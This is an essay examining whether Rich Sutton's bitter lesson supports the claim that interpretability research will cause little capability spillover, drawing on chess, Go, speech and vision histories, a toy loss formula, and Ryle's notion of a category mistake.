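# Does the bitter lesson apply to understanding how trained networks work?

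## The bitter lesson, interpretability and the worry about capabilities

The bitter lesson is a claim about how artificial intelligence (AI) progresses. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), named it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argues that, in the long run, general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, beat systems into which researchers build their own knowledge of a task. Sutton adds that such knowledge helps at first and pleases the researchers, but later the gains level off and the knowledge gets in the way.

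Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its insides. Many people who do it hope to make AI safer, but some of their colleagues fear that understanding networks better will also help people build more capable ones. People sometimes answer this fear with Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that designers who build interpretability findings into a network will lose to rivals who simply add computation, so the findings will do little to speed up AI. This reply applies a maxim about how to build AI to the consequences of studying it, and it is not obvious that the maxim still holds there.

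### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Between the two lie many layers, and much of the work in each comes down to one step:

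a = f(Wx)

Here x is the layer's input, a list of numbers, W is a table of weights, f is a simple fixed function such as "replace anything negative by zero", and a is the list of the layer's activations. For example, if a unit has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the numbers 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2 and outputs 0. The activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay the same.

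Engineers start with random weights, run text through the network and compare its probabilities with the token that really came next. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the right token more probable, and shifts the weight a little that way. After an enormous number of these shifts, the network predicts text well. The engineers chose the architecture (how many layers, and how information passes between tokens), the data and the training procedure, but not the grammar, facts and tricks that ended up in the weights. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that because people don't program these models, "we don't know what strategies they've learned". His example was a model that had learned to plan ahead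 when it wrote poetry, although nobody had told it to.

According to the notes to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, researchers can see everything that happens inside an artificial network, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they see it as billions of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability consists largely of finding units among them that a person can make sense of.

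The obvious unit is the neuron, a single entry in the list of activations. It turns out to be a poor one, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers have moved to features. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to something recognisable, such as text in French or the mention of a particular bridge. The working assumption is that one can write a list of activations approximately as a sum,

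activations ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

where each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, each c is how strongly that feature is present, and nearly all the c's are zero for any one input. To find the patterns, researchers train a second, smaller-purpose network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations out of as few of them as possible. Anthropic's autoencoders found up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, as the forum writer eggsyntax, in *eggsyntax's Shortform*, reported.

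A circuit is a group of such parts, with the weights that connect them, that together carry out a recognisable piece of computation. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and, a page later, has "Ms" again. The circuit uses two attention heads, components that let the model look back at earlier tokens and copy information from them. The first head records at each token which token came just before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Ms". At the second "Ms", the other head looks back for a token marked this way, finds "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This mechanism formed during training without anyone writing it into the model, and people found it afterwards.

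Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones say in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that finding circuits can be labour-intensive, and they propose using features to make it easier. Interpretability also has no settled definition. Researchers who reverse-engineer circuits call their work mechanistic interpretability, while others use "interpretability" for any attempt to predict or describe a model's behaviour from something besides its inputs and outputs. Under the wider definition, the field can take credit, or blame, for more of the improvements in AI.

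### Why understanding might make AI more capable

The safety case for interpretability, like Batson's remark, starts from the fact that engineers don't know what strategies a model has learned. They can test its behaviour, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Looking inside the model might reveal a failure before it happens. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that nobody can stop the progress of the technology, but people can change the order in which they build things. On that view, the value of interpretability depends on its arriving before AI systems become very powerful.

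Capability spillover threatens that order. The term means a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research done for safety or understanding. There is reason to expect it, because understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve. Designers may copy a finding about networks into a new architecture, use it to fix a general method that already works, or let it guide what they train on and what they reward. Findings can also reach those designers easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), has authors from Apollo Research and FAR AI, which work on safety, and from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models in the world.

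For some time this worry was mostly theoretical. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gave a real example, the H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") architecture from December 2022, whose designers had drawn on the induction circuit. The post considers the harm from H3 itself small, because this type of design seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. It still calls such side effects a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but it also notes how much science gains from publication, and it doesn't settle whether to publish.

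A commenter under the post went further and judged the field "net-bad". The commenter argued that any advance in interpretability can serve capabilities or alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it, even an advance equally useful for both will mostly end up serving capabilities. To people reassured that interpretability had produced no lasting capability gains, the commenter replied that it had produced just as few gains in alignment. The commenter proposed targeting the research, particularly at models' values, instead of exploring their workings in general.

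Another participant in the thread pointed out a weak step in this argument. Capability gains may be easier because there are many ways to get them, in which case one more way adds little. If engineers already know twenty easy ways to speed up a model, the twenty-first hardly matters, whereas the first workable method for checking a model for deception would matter a great deal. The participant claimed only that the relative ease of capability work doesn't settle which side gains more, and could even mean that alignment does. The remaining reason to think publishing is "net-bad" is that more readers of a published finding will want to improve models than to align them.

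Others in the thread thought the danger was remote. One wrote that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous in this way, and that a thriving academic field was worth some spillover into capabilities. Another argued that if the methods are too crude to have done anything impressive for safety, we should be equally pessimistic about what they can do for capabilities. That is fair for now, but it isn't reassuring about the future, because anyone who expects interpretability to succeed at safety has to expect the methods to improve.

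### Two uses of the same lesson

The bitter-lesson reply is supposed to do better, since it gives a reason why the gains would fade even if the methods worked. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, made it in a comment on the same case study some time before March 2024. He wrote that earlier designers had also credited interpretability for their advances, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or had persisted as people trained larger models with more computation. In a parenthesis, he attributed this to the bitter lesson, which he said "applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks".

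The parenthesis reports a track record, which anyone can check, and appeals to Sutton's authority to suggest that the record will continue. The word "almost" also matters. When another reader asked for the exceptions, apart from the obvious one of attention, the reply in the thread listed residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back to the output), layer normalisation (a rescaling of activations that keeps training stable) and better ways of telling the network where in a text each token stands. These are central parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. If almost every structural idea fails but the few that succeed end up in nearly every model, the failure rate is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

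Chan saw this but did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. He argued that researchers can learn little from any one case because so few advances stick, and that one that did stick could have a very large effect. He also thought H3 should not change anyone's opinion much in either direction.

Chan, one of the people who made this reply, became less confident in it within a few months or, at most, a little over a year. In March 2024 he read the paper on Mamba, an architecture in the same family as H3 that performed as well as transformers trained with the same amount of computation and needed much less computation to run. That paper, too, named mechanistic interpretability as one of its inspirations. Chan doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, since studying how models do on toy tasks is an old idea, and he said he didn't know whether Mamba was a big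 deal. But he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, and he wrote that the claim that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models "feels substantially weaker now".

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, discusses a related claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper he wrote in August 2025 for a meeting of researchers in the field. He often hears sceptics say that, according to the bitter lesson, interpretability won't lead to lasting improvements. He traces this claim to a combination of two other complaints: that AI is engineering, and engineers advance by results with little need for understanding, and that interpretability has played no prominent part in the great advances so far. Combined with Sutton's argument,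 these complaints suggest that the lack of results will be permanent, because proposals that come out of interpretability are highly customised and customised systems lose to simple ones that scale. Potts rejects the premise that the proposals must be customised.

Chan meant to calm people who fear that interpretability will improve AI, whereas the sceptics Potts describes dismiss the field because they think it won't. Potts wants the improvements that a worried safety researcher would count as spillover, and he urges his colleagues to "book some more concrete wins" in making models better.

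The claim needs stronger evidence when it is used to decide what is safe to release than when it is used to decide where to spend a research budget. If the sceptics are wrong, some research groups will miss a useful tool for a few years, and their competitors will probably show them the mistake. If the reassurance is wrong, people who hoped to understand AI before it became powerful will have helped it become powerful sooner, and they can't take back what they have published.

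Chan and the sceptics also both assume, without defending it, that Sutton's warning about human knowledge covers knowledge of trained networks. Sutton wrote about researchers who build what people know about a task into a system, as when a chess programmer programs in the rule that a rook is worth five pawns. Knowledge of the induction circuit is knowledge about a network, which acquired the circuit through learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. Even people who apply the essay to language models don't always mean the same thing by "human knowledge". *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) uses the phrase for the facts and linguistic patterns in the text that models train on, and argues that language models can't avoid depending on it. If findings about trained networks are a different kind of thing from the knowledge Sutton had in mind, citing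 him against the worry about spillover is a category error, because his verdict doesn't apply to them.

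## What Sutton's essay warns against, and why built-in knowledge stops paying

Sutton bases his warning about built-in knowledge on 70 years of AI research. The underlying reason, he argues, is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Most researchers have worked as if the amount available were constant, in which case, he grants, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and researchers who relied on their own knowledge are badly placed to use it.

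Sutton's evidence is the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in some kind of knowledge and a more general method later replaced it, although the histories are less tidy than his short account.

### Chess and Go

A chess program can choose a move by searching. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for as many moves as time allows. Then it scores the final positions and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force against an opponent who also plays well. A faster machine can run the same program deeper and play better, without anyone learning anything new about chess. A program can also use what strong players know, so that it examines fewer lines and judges them better. Sutton writes that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods that relied on human understanding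 of the special structure of the game. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine built around massive, deep search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The researchers who had relied on human knowledge took it badly, saying that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play chess that way.

But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who calls himself a non-expert outsider, drew on an overview paper by three of the machine's makers. At its peak Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. Some came from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook with a pawn in its way about half the credit for an open file if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. The makers thought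 this rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right. The match showed that knowledge with an enormous amount of search beat knowledge with less search.

A clearer example in Sutton's favour came about two decades later. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, with no hand-made features, and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen counts this in Sutton's favour, but he also guesses that the same approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

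Sutton writes that Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. All of that effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once people found a way to apply search effectively at scale. Learning helped make this possible. A Go program that searches ahead still has to judge the positions it reaches, and nobody had written a good rule for judging them. The successful programs learned a value function, which takes a position and returns a number that predicts how the game will end.

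In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton described one way to learn such a function. When a program takes one of its opponent's pieces and its prediction of winning goes up, that rise immediately reinforces the move, so the program doesn't have to wait for the result of the game. AlphaZero used this method, called temporal difference learning, whereas its predecessor AlphaGo waited for the final outcomes. Gerry Tesauro had already used it for backgammon in TD-Gammon, and Sutton regards AlphaGo as largely a much larger version of that work, with an innovation in how it searched.

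Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel that AlphaZero's style had greatly impressed him. AlphaZero gives up material for a better position and will play on for a long time without winning the material back. A program that scored positions mainly by the textbook values of the pieces would have counted many of those moves as mistakes. The textbook values are right on average, but a program with those values fixed in it will keep misjudging the positions where they are wrong.

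### Speech and vision

Sutton describes a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then works out which chain of states most probably produced a new recording. The entrants using these models won, with much more computation and much less knowledge of phonetics. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning then used even less human knowledge, even more computation and huge training sets.

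But the hidden Markov models also had phonetics built into them. Lydia Nottingham, who reviewed the bitter lesson six years on, describes how engineers first converted the raw sound into a set of hand-designed measurements, then fed these to a hidden Markov model in which each state stood for part of a phoneme. In 2020, a system called wav2vec 2.0 dropped both steps. It learned its own representation of the sound from the raw waveform, and a second part of the network learned representations that take account of the surrounding sound. Nottingham says these later representations correspond to human phonemes.

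So the phoneticians were right that speech has phonemes, and a network that wasn't given a list of them learned something similar. Sutton's argument holds even when the built-in knowledge is true, as long as a system does better in the end by finding the structure for itself, along with whatever else in the signal the experts' list leaves out. The example also shows that "general" is relative. Hidden Markov models were the general method of the 1970s, but by 2020 they were part of the hand-built machinery that a more general method made unnecessary.

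Much the same happened in vision. Sutton writes that early researchers looked for edges, described objects as generalised cylinders (an arm, for instance, as a tapering tube), and used SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. These descriptions stay much the same when the image is turned or resized. He says the field has discarded all of this, and that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. In a convolution, the network slides a small grid of weights over the image, applying the same weights at every position, so a detector that finds a vertical edge in the top left corner also finds one in the bottom right.

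Convolution itself builds in knowledge about images, because it assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Nottingham reports that networks with learned attention, in which any part of the image can draw on any other, later outperformed networks built on hand-made spatial assumptions like this one. She concludes that designers can get from scale what they used to build in. Nielsen was more doubtful. As he understood it, the best image networks still used image-specific designs, and he thought the attempts to do without them were fun but looked like stunts. He added that he hadn't followed the recent work, and the later success of attention is evidence against his view on this example. Attention hasn't removed every assumption from vision networks, but it has removed one that Sutton still listed as remaining in 2019.

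### Why the head start runs out

From these cases Sutton draws a pattern in four steps:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

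People who quote the essay tend to forget its second step, that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". By saying "always", Sutton concedes more than his argument requires. He adds that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, for three reasons.

Researchers have limited time, so a group that spends three years refining its treatment of pawn structure hasn't spent them on making search faster. They also become committed to the approach they have worked on. Sutton said in the interview with Patel that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and that more scalable methods then overtake them. He called the psychological explanation speculation, and said only that this is what has always happened. He also argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer take full advantage of general methods that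 use computation. A chess program that checks hundreds of rules for every position, for example, will evaluate fewer positions a second than one that checks ten, and each new rule has to work alongside all the old ones.

Only the last of these would still apply to a research group with unlimited time and no pride. Sutton gives no equation for it, but a toy one shows how the same piece of knowledge can help at first and hurt later. It is purely an illustration, with made-up numbers:

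L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the system does. C is the amount of computation the system uses. A is the part of the loss that computation can reduce, measured at C = 1, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. E is a floor, the loss that remains however much computation is added. Built-in knowledge lowers A, because the system doesn't have to discover what its designers already know. It also raises E, because more computation can't correct what the designers got wrong or left out.

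Suppose α = 0.1, so a thousand times more computation halves the reducible part of the loss. Suppose also that the general method has A = 1 and no floor, and the method with built-in knowledge has A = 0.5 and a floor of 0.2.

| Computation C | Loss of the general method | Loss of the knowledge-built method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 9,500 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
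| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The two methods perform equally well when C^(−0.1) = 0.2 + 0.5·C^(−0.1), which gives C^(−0.1) = 0.4, so C = 2.5^10, or about 9,500. Below that point, the designers who used their knowledge are ahead. The general method would need about 35 times as much computation to match them at C = 1, and about three times as much at C = 1,000. Past 9,500, it needs less than they do. The designers' knowledge is just as good throughout, but it saves a smaller share of the computation as C grows.

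This also fits Sutton's remark about research projects. If the computation available for a given budget doubled every two years, growing 9,500-fold would take a little over 13 doublings, or about 26 years. Someone who started at C = 1 with a three-year grant would see the knowledge-built method win every comparison during the grant, and would have good evidence for preferring it.

The result depends heavily on the floor, however. If the floor is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the methods draw level at 5^10, or about 9.8 million, which takes about 46 years at the same pace. Halving the error in the built-in knowledge therefore moves the crossing point by a factor of about a thousand. This sensitivity is the problem with the essay's word "ultimately", which Nielsen complains could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, and so gives no guidance to someone choosing a method now. Nielsen expects the fall in the cost of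 computation to slow gradually, but he guesses that there may be another factor of a million or more to come over the next few decades. In the toy example, starting from C = 1, a factor of a million is more than enough to pass the crossing point if the floor is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1. Nobody can tell the floor of a real method from its design, so in practice designers find out which case they are in when their progress stops.

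The reversal can also happen without a floor. Suppose the knowledge is correct but makes the method so awkward that it improves less with each extra unit of computation, with α = 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its loss is then 0.5·C^(−0.05), and the general method catches up at C = 2^20, about a million. This case is closer to Sutton's point about complicated methods, while the floor is closer to his point about gains that level off.

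But if the knowledge brings no floor and leaves α unchanged, the general method never catches up. With A = 1 against A = 0.5, it needs 2^10 = 1,024 times as much computation to match its rival at every scale. The formula therefore yields Sutton's result only if built-in knowledge limits later gains from computation. His histories of chess, Go, speech and vision support that assumption in those fields. Whether it holds elsewhere, including for insight into networks, depends on the knowledge.

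### How Sutton has restated the lesson

People who build large language models often cite *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling them up. When Patel raised this, Sutton called it an interesting question whether the models are an example of the lesson. He said they are clearly a way to use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. The more knowledge people put in, the better the models do, which he said feels good. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be one more example of step four.

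Patel asked why one couldn't begin with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and then turned to the scalable method. He said this wasn't a bad idea in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. This argument is weaker than it looks because it rests on the record of people who wouldn't give up their approach. According to Patel, the builders of language models already expect most future computation to go into learning from experience. If they do switch, they won't have made the mistake Sutton describes.

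"Human knowledge" also has a broader meaning in the interview than in the four histories, where it meant what researchers wrote into a system by hand, such as the value of a rook or a list of phonemes. In the interview, as for Rogers, it includes what the system learns from text that people wrote. Only the hand-written kind complicates the method. The complaint about the learned kind is that people will run out of things to give the model.

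Sutton has also stated the lesson more loosely. Patel summarised it as a claim that hand-crafted tuning by researchers may work but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. Patel then asked what would follow once AI systems could do the research, since the supply of hand-crafting would grow as fast as computation. Sutton doubted that the question made sense, and pointed out that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. But soon afterwards he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that doesn't have to apply to the next 70. I think Patel's question is a good one. If AI systems did the research, only one of the essay's three reasons would clearly still apply, the one about complicated methods. The one about researchers' time would not, and the one about their pride probably would not either.

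In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that the lesson is to find the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably, and that people have to invent those techniques. He warned against reading it as advice to use as much computation as possible.

By 2026 Sutton had condensed the lesson to 26 words, which he recited roughly from memory in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He said AI researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it often has, and should focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that researchers still need "fancy algorithms", provided that the algorithms scale with computation. When an interviewer added "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed "data" to "human input".

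Javed, Sutton's former student, applied that standard to synthetic data, which is training data that many laboratories now generate artificially. He asked who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. Somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, so the method still depends on human experts, however many machines it runs on. By this standard, a human idea is harmless if further improvement then needs only more computation, but it becomes a bottleneck if each improvement needs more of the experts' time.

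Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. He imagines people copying a trained robot and letting the copy continue learning from where the original stopped. The copy would start with a lot of knowledge, but the original would have learned it. He doesn't think the existing general methods are good enough, either. In July 2026 he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab. The Decoder, in *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, quoted him as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The company therefore relies on human insight into how learning should work.

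### Search and learning are human inventions too

That bet raises an old objection to the essay. People invented search, attention and convolution by thinking hard about problems. If these methods count as human knowledge, then AI's progress is partly due to human knowledge. Shimon Whiteson, another reinforcement learning researcher, called his reply to Sutton the "Sweet Lesson". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the week after the essay appeared with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that the newer methods move human ingenuity elsewhere rather than remove it.

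Sutton himself has given some support for this. He told Patel that gradient descent makes a network solve the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it makes the network generalise well to new ones. Where networks do generalise well, he said, "The researchers did it", by trying things until they found a representation that worked. He regards this as a defect and wants algorithms that would make networks generalise well automatically. But by his own account, the success of deep learning so far has depended on a good deal of human adjustment.

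Nielsen collects harder cases from the sciences. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems are close to hopeless with ordinary deep learning but become workable when designers build in the symmetries of the problem. His example was lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid of points. A symmetry here is a change that makes no difference to the physics, such as shifting the whole grid by one place. Cranmer thought that a network without built-in symmetries needs much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and added protein folding, molecular simulation and computer graphics to the list. He suggested that the bitter lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

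The toy formula helps explain Rezende's suggestion. The usual value of a rook is a summary with exceptions, so building it in adds a floor. The symmetry of a physical law has no exceptions, as far as anyone knows, so a designer can build it in and lose nothing later. The general method then always stays 1,024 times behind, and the gap would grow if the disadvantage is exponential, as Cranmer guesses it may be. Nielsen goes further and points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that algorithms based on human understanding have improved the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster hardware has. Nielsen thinks that saying these aren't AI problems defines AI as whatever human understanding has trouble with, which would make the lesson true by definition.

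Sutton answers part of this in the essay's last paragraph. Because the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", he wants designers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". A meta-method is a way of finding things out, as opposed to something already found. People invent the meta-methods, but Sutton wants the search for good approximations to be done "by our methods, not by us". Tree search meets this standard because it contains no knowledge of chess. Attention also meets it, because it leaves the network to learn which parts of an input matter. The rule about rooks and pawns does not, because the search was supposed to find it.

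Convolution is harder to classify because it is a learning method with one fact about images built in, which is that shifting a picture sideways doesn't change what is in it. That fact is a symmetry, and Sutton lists symmetries, along with space, objects and multiple agents, among the things designers should not build in. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he credits modern vision networks with using convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". The most natural way to reconcile the two passages is to read him as describing a trend, in which each generation of systems has fewer such facts built in than the one before. Attention's later success in vision fits that reading. Lattice field theory doesn't, and there the physicists who build in symmetries seem to have the stronger case.

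The distinction between methods and discoveries therefore holds despite the objection, though the boundary is somewhat blurred. It also clarifies which human contributions the essay doesn't warn against. Someone who finds a better learning rule without knowing or caring whether a network will use it to play chess or transcribe speech has built in no knowledge of either task. Sutton has spent his career looking for such rules.

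## Knowledge of a domain and knowledge of a trained network

Sutton's essay does not directly address the induction circuit, which is neither a learning rule nor a fact about a subject like chess or phonetics. Anyone who cites the essay against the worry about spillover therefore has to extend his warning to cover findings like this circuit. Whether that is justified depends on what he was warning against. For any piece of knowledge, it helps to ask what it is about, who found it, and where somebody puts it.

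### Four pieces of knowledge

Sutton criticizes researchers who rely on "their human knowledge of the domain" and try "to build knowledge into their agents". In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts and learns from the results, and the domain is the task it faces. Nielsen also reads this as a warning against building in "expert domain knowledge". The chess rule that a rook is worth five pawns is an example of such knowledge. Players worked it out, and a programmer types it into the part of the agent that scores positions.

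A scaling law is a formula that predicts how far a network's loss will fall as its makers add weights, data and computation. Researchers find one by training many networks of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The toy loss formula, with its floor and its exponent, has the same general shape. A scaling law is human knowledge, but it is knowledge about networks, and the finished model doesn't contain it. Engineers use it to decide how large to make the next network and how much text to train it on. It would be strange to cite the bitter lesson against scaling laws, because they help people use computation well.

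Knowledge of the induction circuit is knowledge of a trained network. The circuit lets a model guess that "Okafor" will follow "Ms" when "Ms Okafor" has appeared earlier in the text. Gradient descent produced this mechanism, and people discovered it some years later. Their discovery was published in a paper, and it changes no system until somebody decides to use it.

Finally, knowledge of a network's insides can help engineers repair its training. The unit described earlier, with the weights 2 and −1, outputs 0 when it receives the numbers 1 and 4, because its sum is −2. Raising the first weight to 2.1 makes the sum −1.9, and the output is still 0. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes like this, but here no small change affects the output. If this happens on every input, the unit stops learning, and engineers call it dead. One cause is an early training step so large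 that it throws the weights too far. An engineer who looks at the activations and sees many units stuck at zero can respond by making the first steps smaller. The repair works equally well whether the network is learning to play chess or to transcribe speech.

| Piece of knowledge | What it is about | Who found it | Where people put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook is worth five pawns | Chess | People | Into the agent |
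| A scaling law | Networks in general | People, from many training runs | Nowhere; engineers consult it when they plan |
| The induction circuit | A trained network | Learning produced the circuit; people noticed it | Nowhere, unless a designer copies it |
| Smaller first steps, to avoid dead units | How networks train | People, from looking at activations | Into the training method |

Only the chess rule has all the features of the cases in Sutton's essay. But the columns are not fully independent, because learning how a network works can also teach someone about its domain. Someone who works out the induction circuit also learns that, in text, a name that has followed "Ms" once will probably follow it again. Someone who finds units for phonemes in a speech network has rediscovered some phonetics. If that person then writes the phonemes into the next speech system by hand, the new system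 has built-in domain knowledge, even though that knowledge came from a network.

Sutton's claim that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run" is harder to fit into the distinction between knowledge of a domain and knowledge of a trained network. He says that speech researchers tried to make their systems work the way they believed their own minds worked. A theory of how people think is knowledge, or a guess, about a mind rather than about chess or speech, so it looks more like interpretability than knowledge of a rook's value does.

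Still, the speech researchers relied on introspection, which is a poor guide to what brains do. Someone with a theory about the induction circuit can test it by switching off the two attention heads and seeing whether the model stops guessing "Okafor". The speech researchers also described the human mind in order to build a different system, whereas an interpretability researcher describes the network itself. These differences make the interpretability researcher's description more likely to be true. But as the phonemes showed, building even a true description into a system as a fixed part can hold the system back if it could have found something better.

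### What Sutton says in his last lines

Sutton objects to people building their own knowledge of a domain into an agent. He is fine with an agent containing learned knowledge, such as the chess knowledge in AlphaZero, and he is happy for people to copy a trained robot with everything it has learned. Knowledge that people find but leave in a textbook doesn't make any system worse. It is less clear whether his objection covers people discovering something about networks and building that into an agent.

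In his last lines, he says he wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Taken literally, this covers any human discovery that ends up in an agent, including one about circuits rather than the domain. It doesn't cover a discovery that engineers use to plan a training run or to find out why one went wrong.

Sutton then gives a reason for not building in our discoveries that is unrelated to the price of computation. Doing so, he writes, "only makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". Seventy years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a similar contrast about people in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). When we judge someone's intellect, he wrote, we care less about the truths they already know than about their ability to discover truths.

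A researcher who shares that aim has a reason to look inside trained networks, since gradient descent is one of the few processes of discovery that people can stop, rewind and examine. This only partly supports interpretability, because most of the field's findings are features and circuits that training discovered, rather than explanations of how training discovers them. Research on how and when a circuit forms during training comes closer to what Sutton says he wants.

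### The bitter-lesson reply, step by step

People usually give the reply in a sentence or less. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. In the long run, systems with human knowledge built in lose to general methods that use more computation.
2. Interpretability gives people knowledge of how trained networks work.
3. When people use that knowledge to improve an AI system, they build human knowledge into it.
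4. So, in the long run, the improved systems will lose to general methods that use more computation.
5. So interpretability will cause little capability spillover.

The word "knowledge" means different things in the first and third steps. In the first step, which is Sutton's, it means what people know about a task, and "built in" means written into the agent. In the third, it means what people know about networks, and "built in" covers anything they do with that knowledge.

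If "knowledge" keeps Sutton's meaning throughout, the third step of the argument is false as a general claim, because an engineer who makes the first training steps smaller isn't building in knowledge of any task. If it means whatever people know, wherever they put it, the third step is true but the first is false, since people also worked out tree search and temporal difference learning, which are among the winning methods in Sutton's histories.

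The last step also fails to address the worry about spillover, which is about speed. Even if hand-made improvements won't survive into the final systems, they could still affect how soon those systems arrive. This is the fallacy of irrelevant conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates with an attempt to refute the claim that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada by proving that it isn't the biggest.

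### Whether it is a category error

Ryle coined the term "category mistake", and *The Concept of Mind* is largely an attack on one, the doctrine that a person consists of a body and a separate, private mind. He traced this doctrine mainly to Descartes. Ryle accepted the ordinary facts about mental life but objected that philosophers presented them as if they belonged to one logical type when they belonged to another.

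Ryle explained the idea with simple cases. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. There is nothing else to show him, because the University is just the way those things fit together. A foreigner at a cricket match learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, and then wonders whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

Ryle was less interested in people who don't know how to use a word than in people who use it well in familiar settings but make mistakes with it when they think abstractly. For example, someone may talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer and still be unable to say why he never meets him in the street. An AI researcher who uses "human knowledge" correctly about chess programs could make the same kind of mistake when talking about circuits in a trained network.

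One of Ryle's tests is whether two terms can sensibly be joined in one sentence. A customer can say that she bought a left glove and a right glove, but not that she bought a left glove, a right glove and a pair of gloves. The bitter-lesson reply passes this test. It makes sense to say that designers have built the value of a rook, a list of phonemes and a copy of the induction circuit into their systems, because a person can put all of these into a program.

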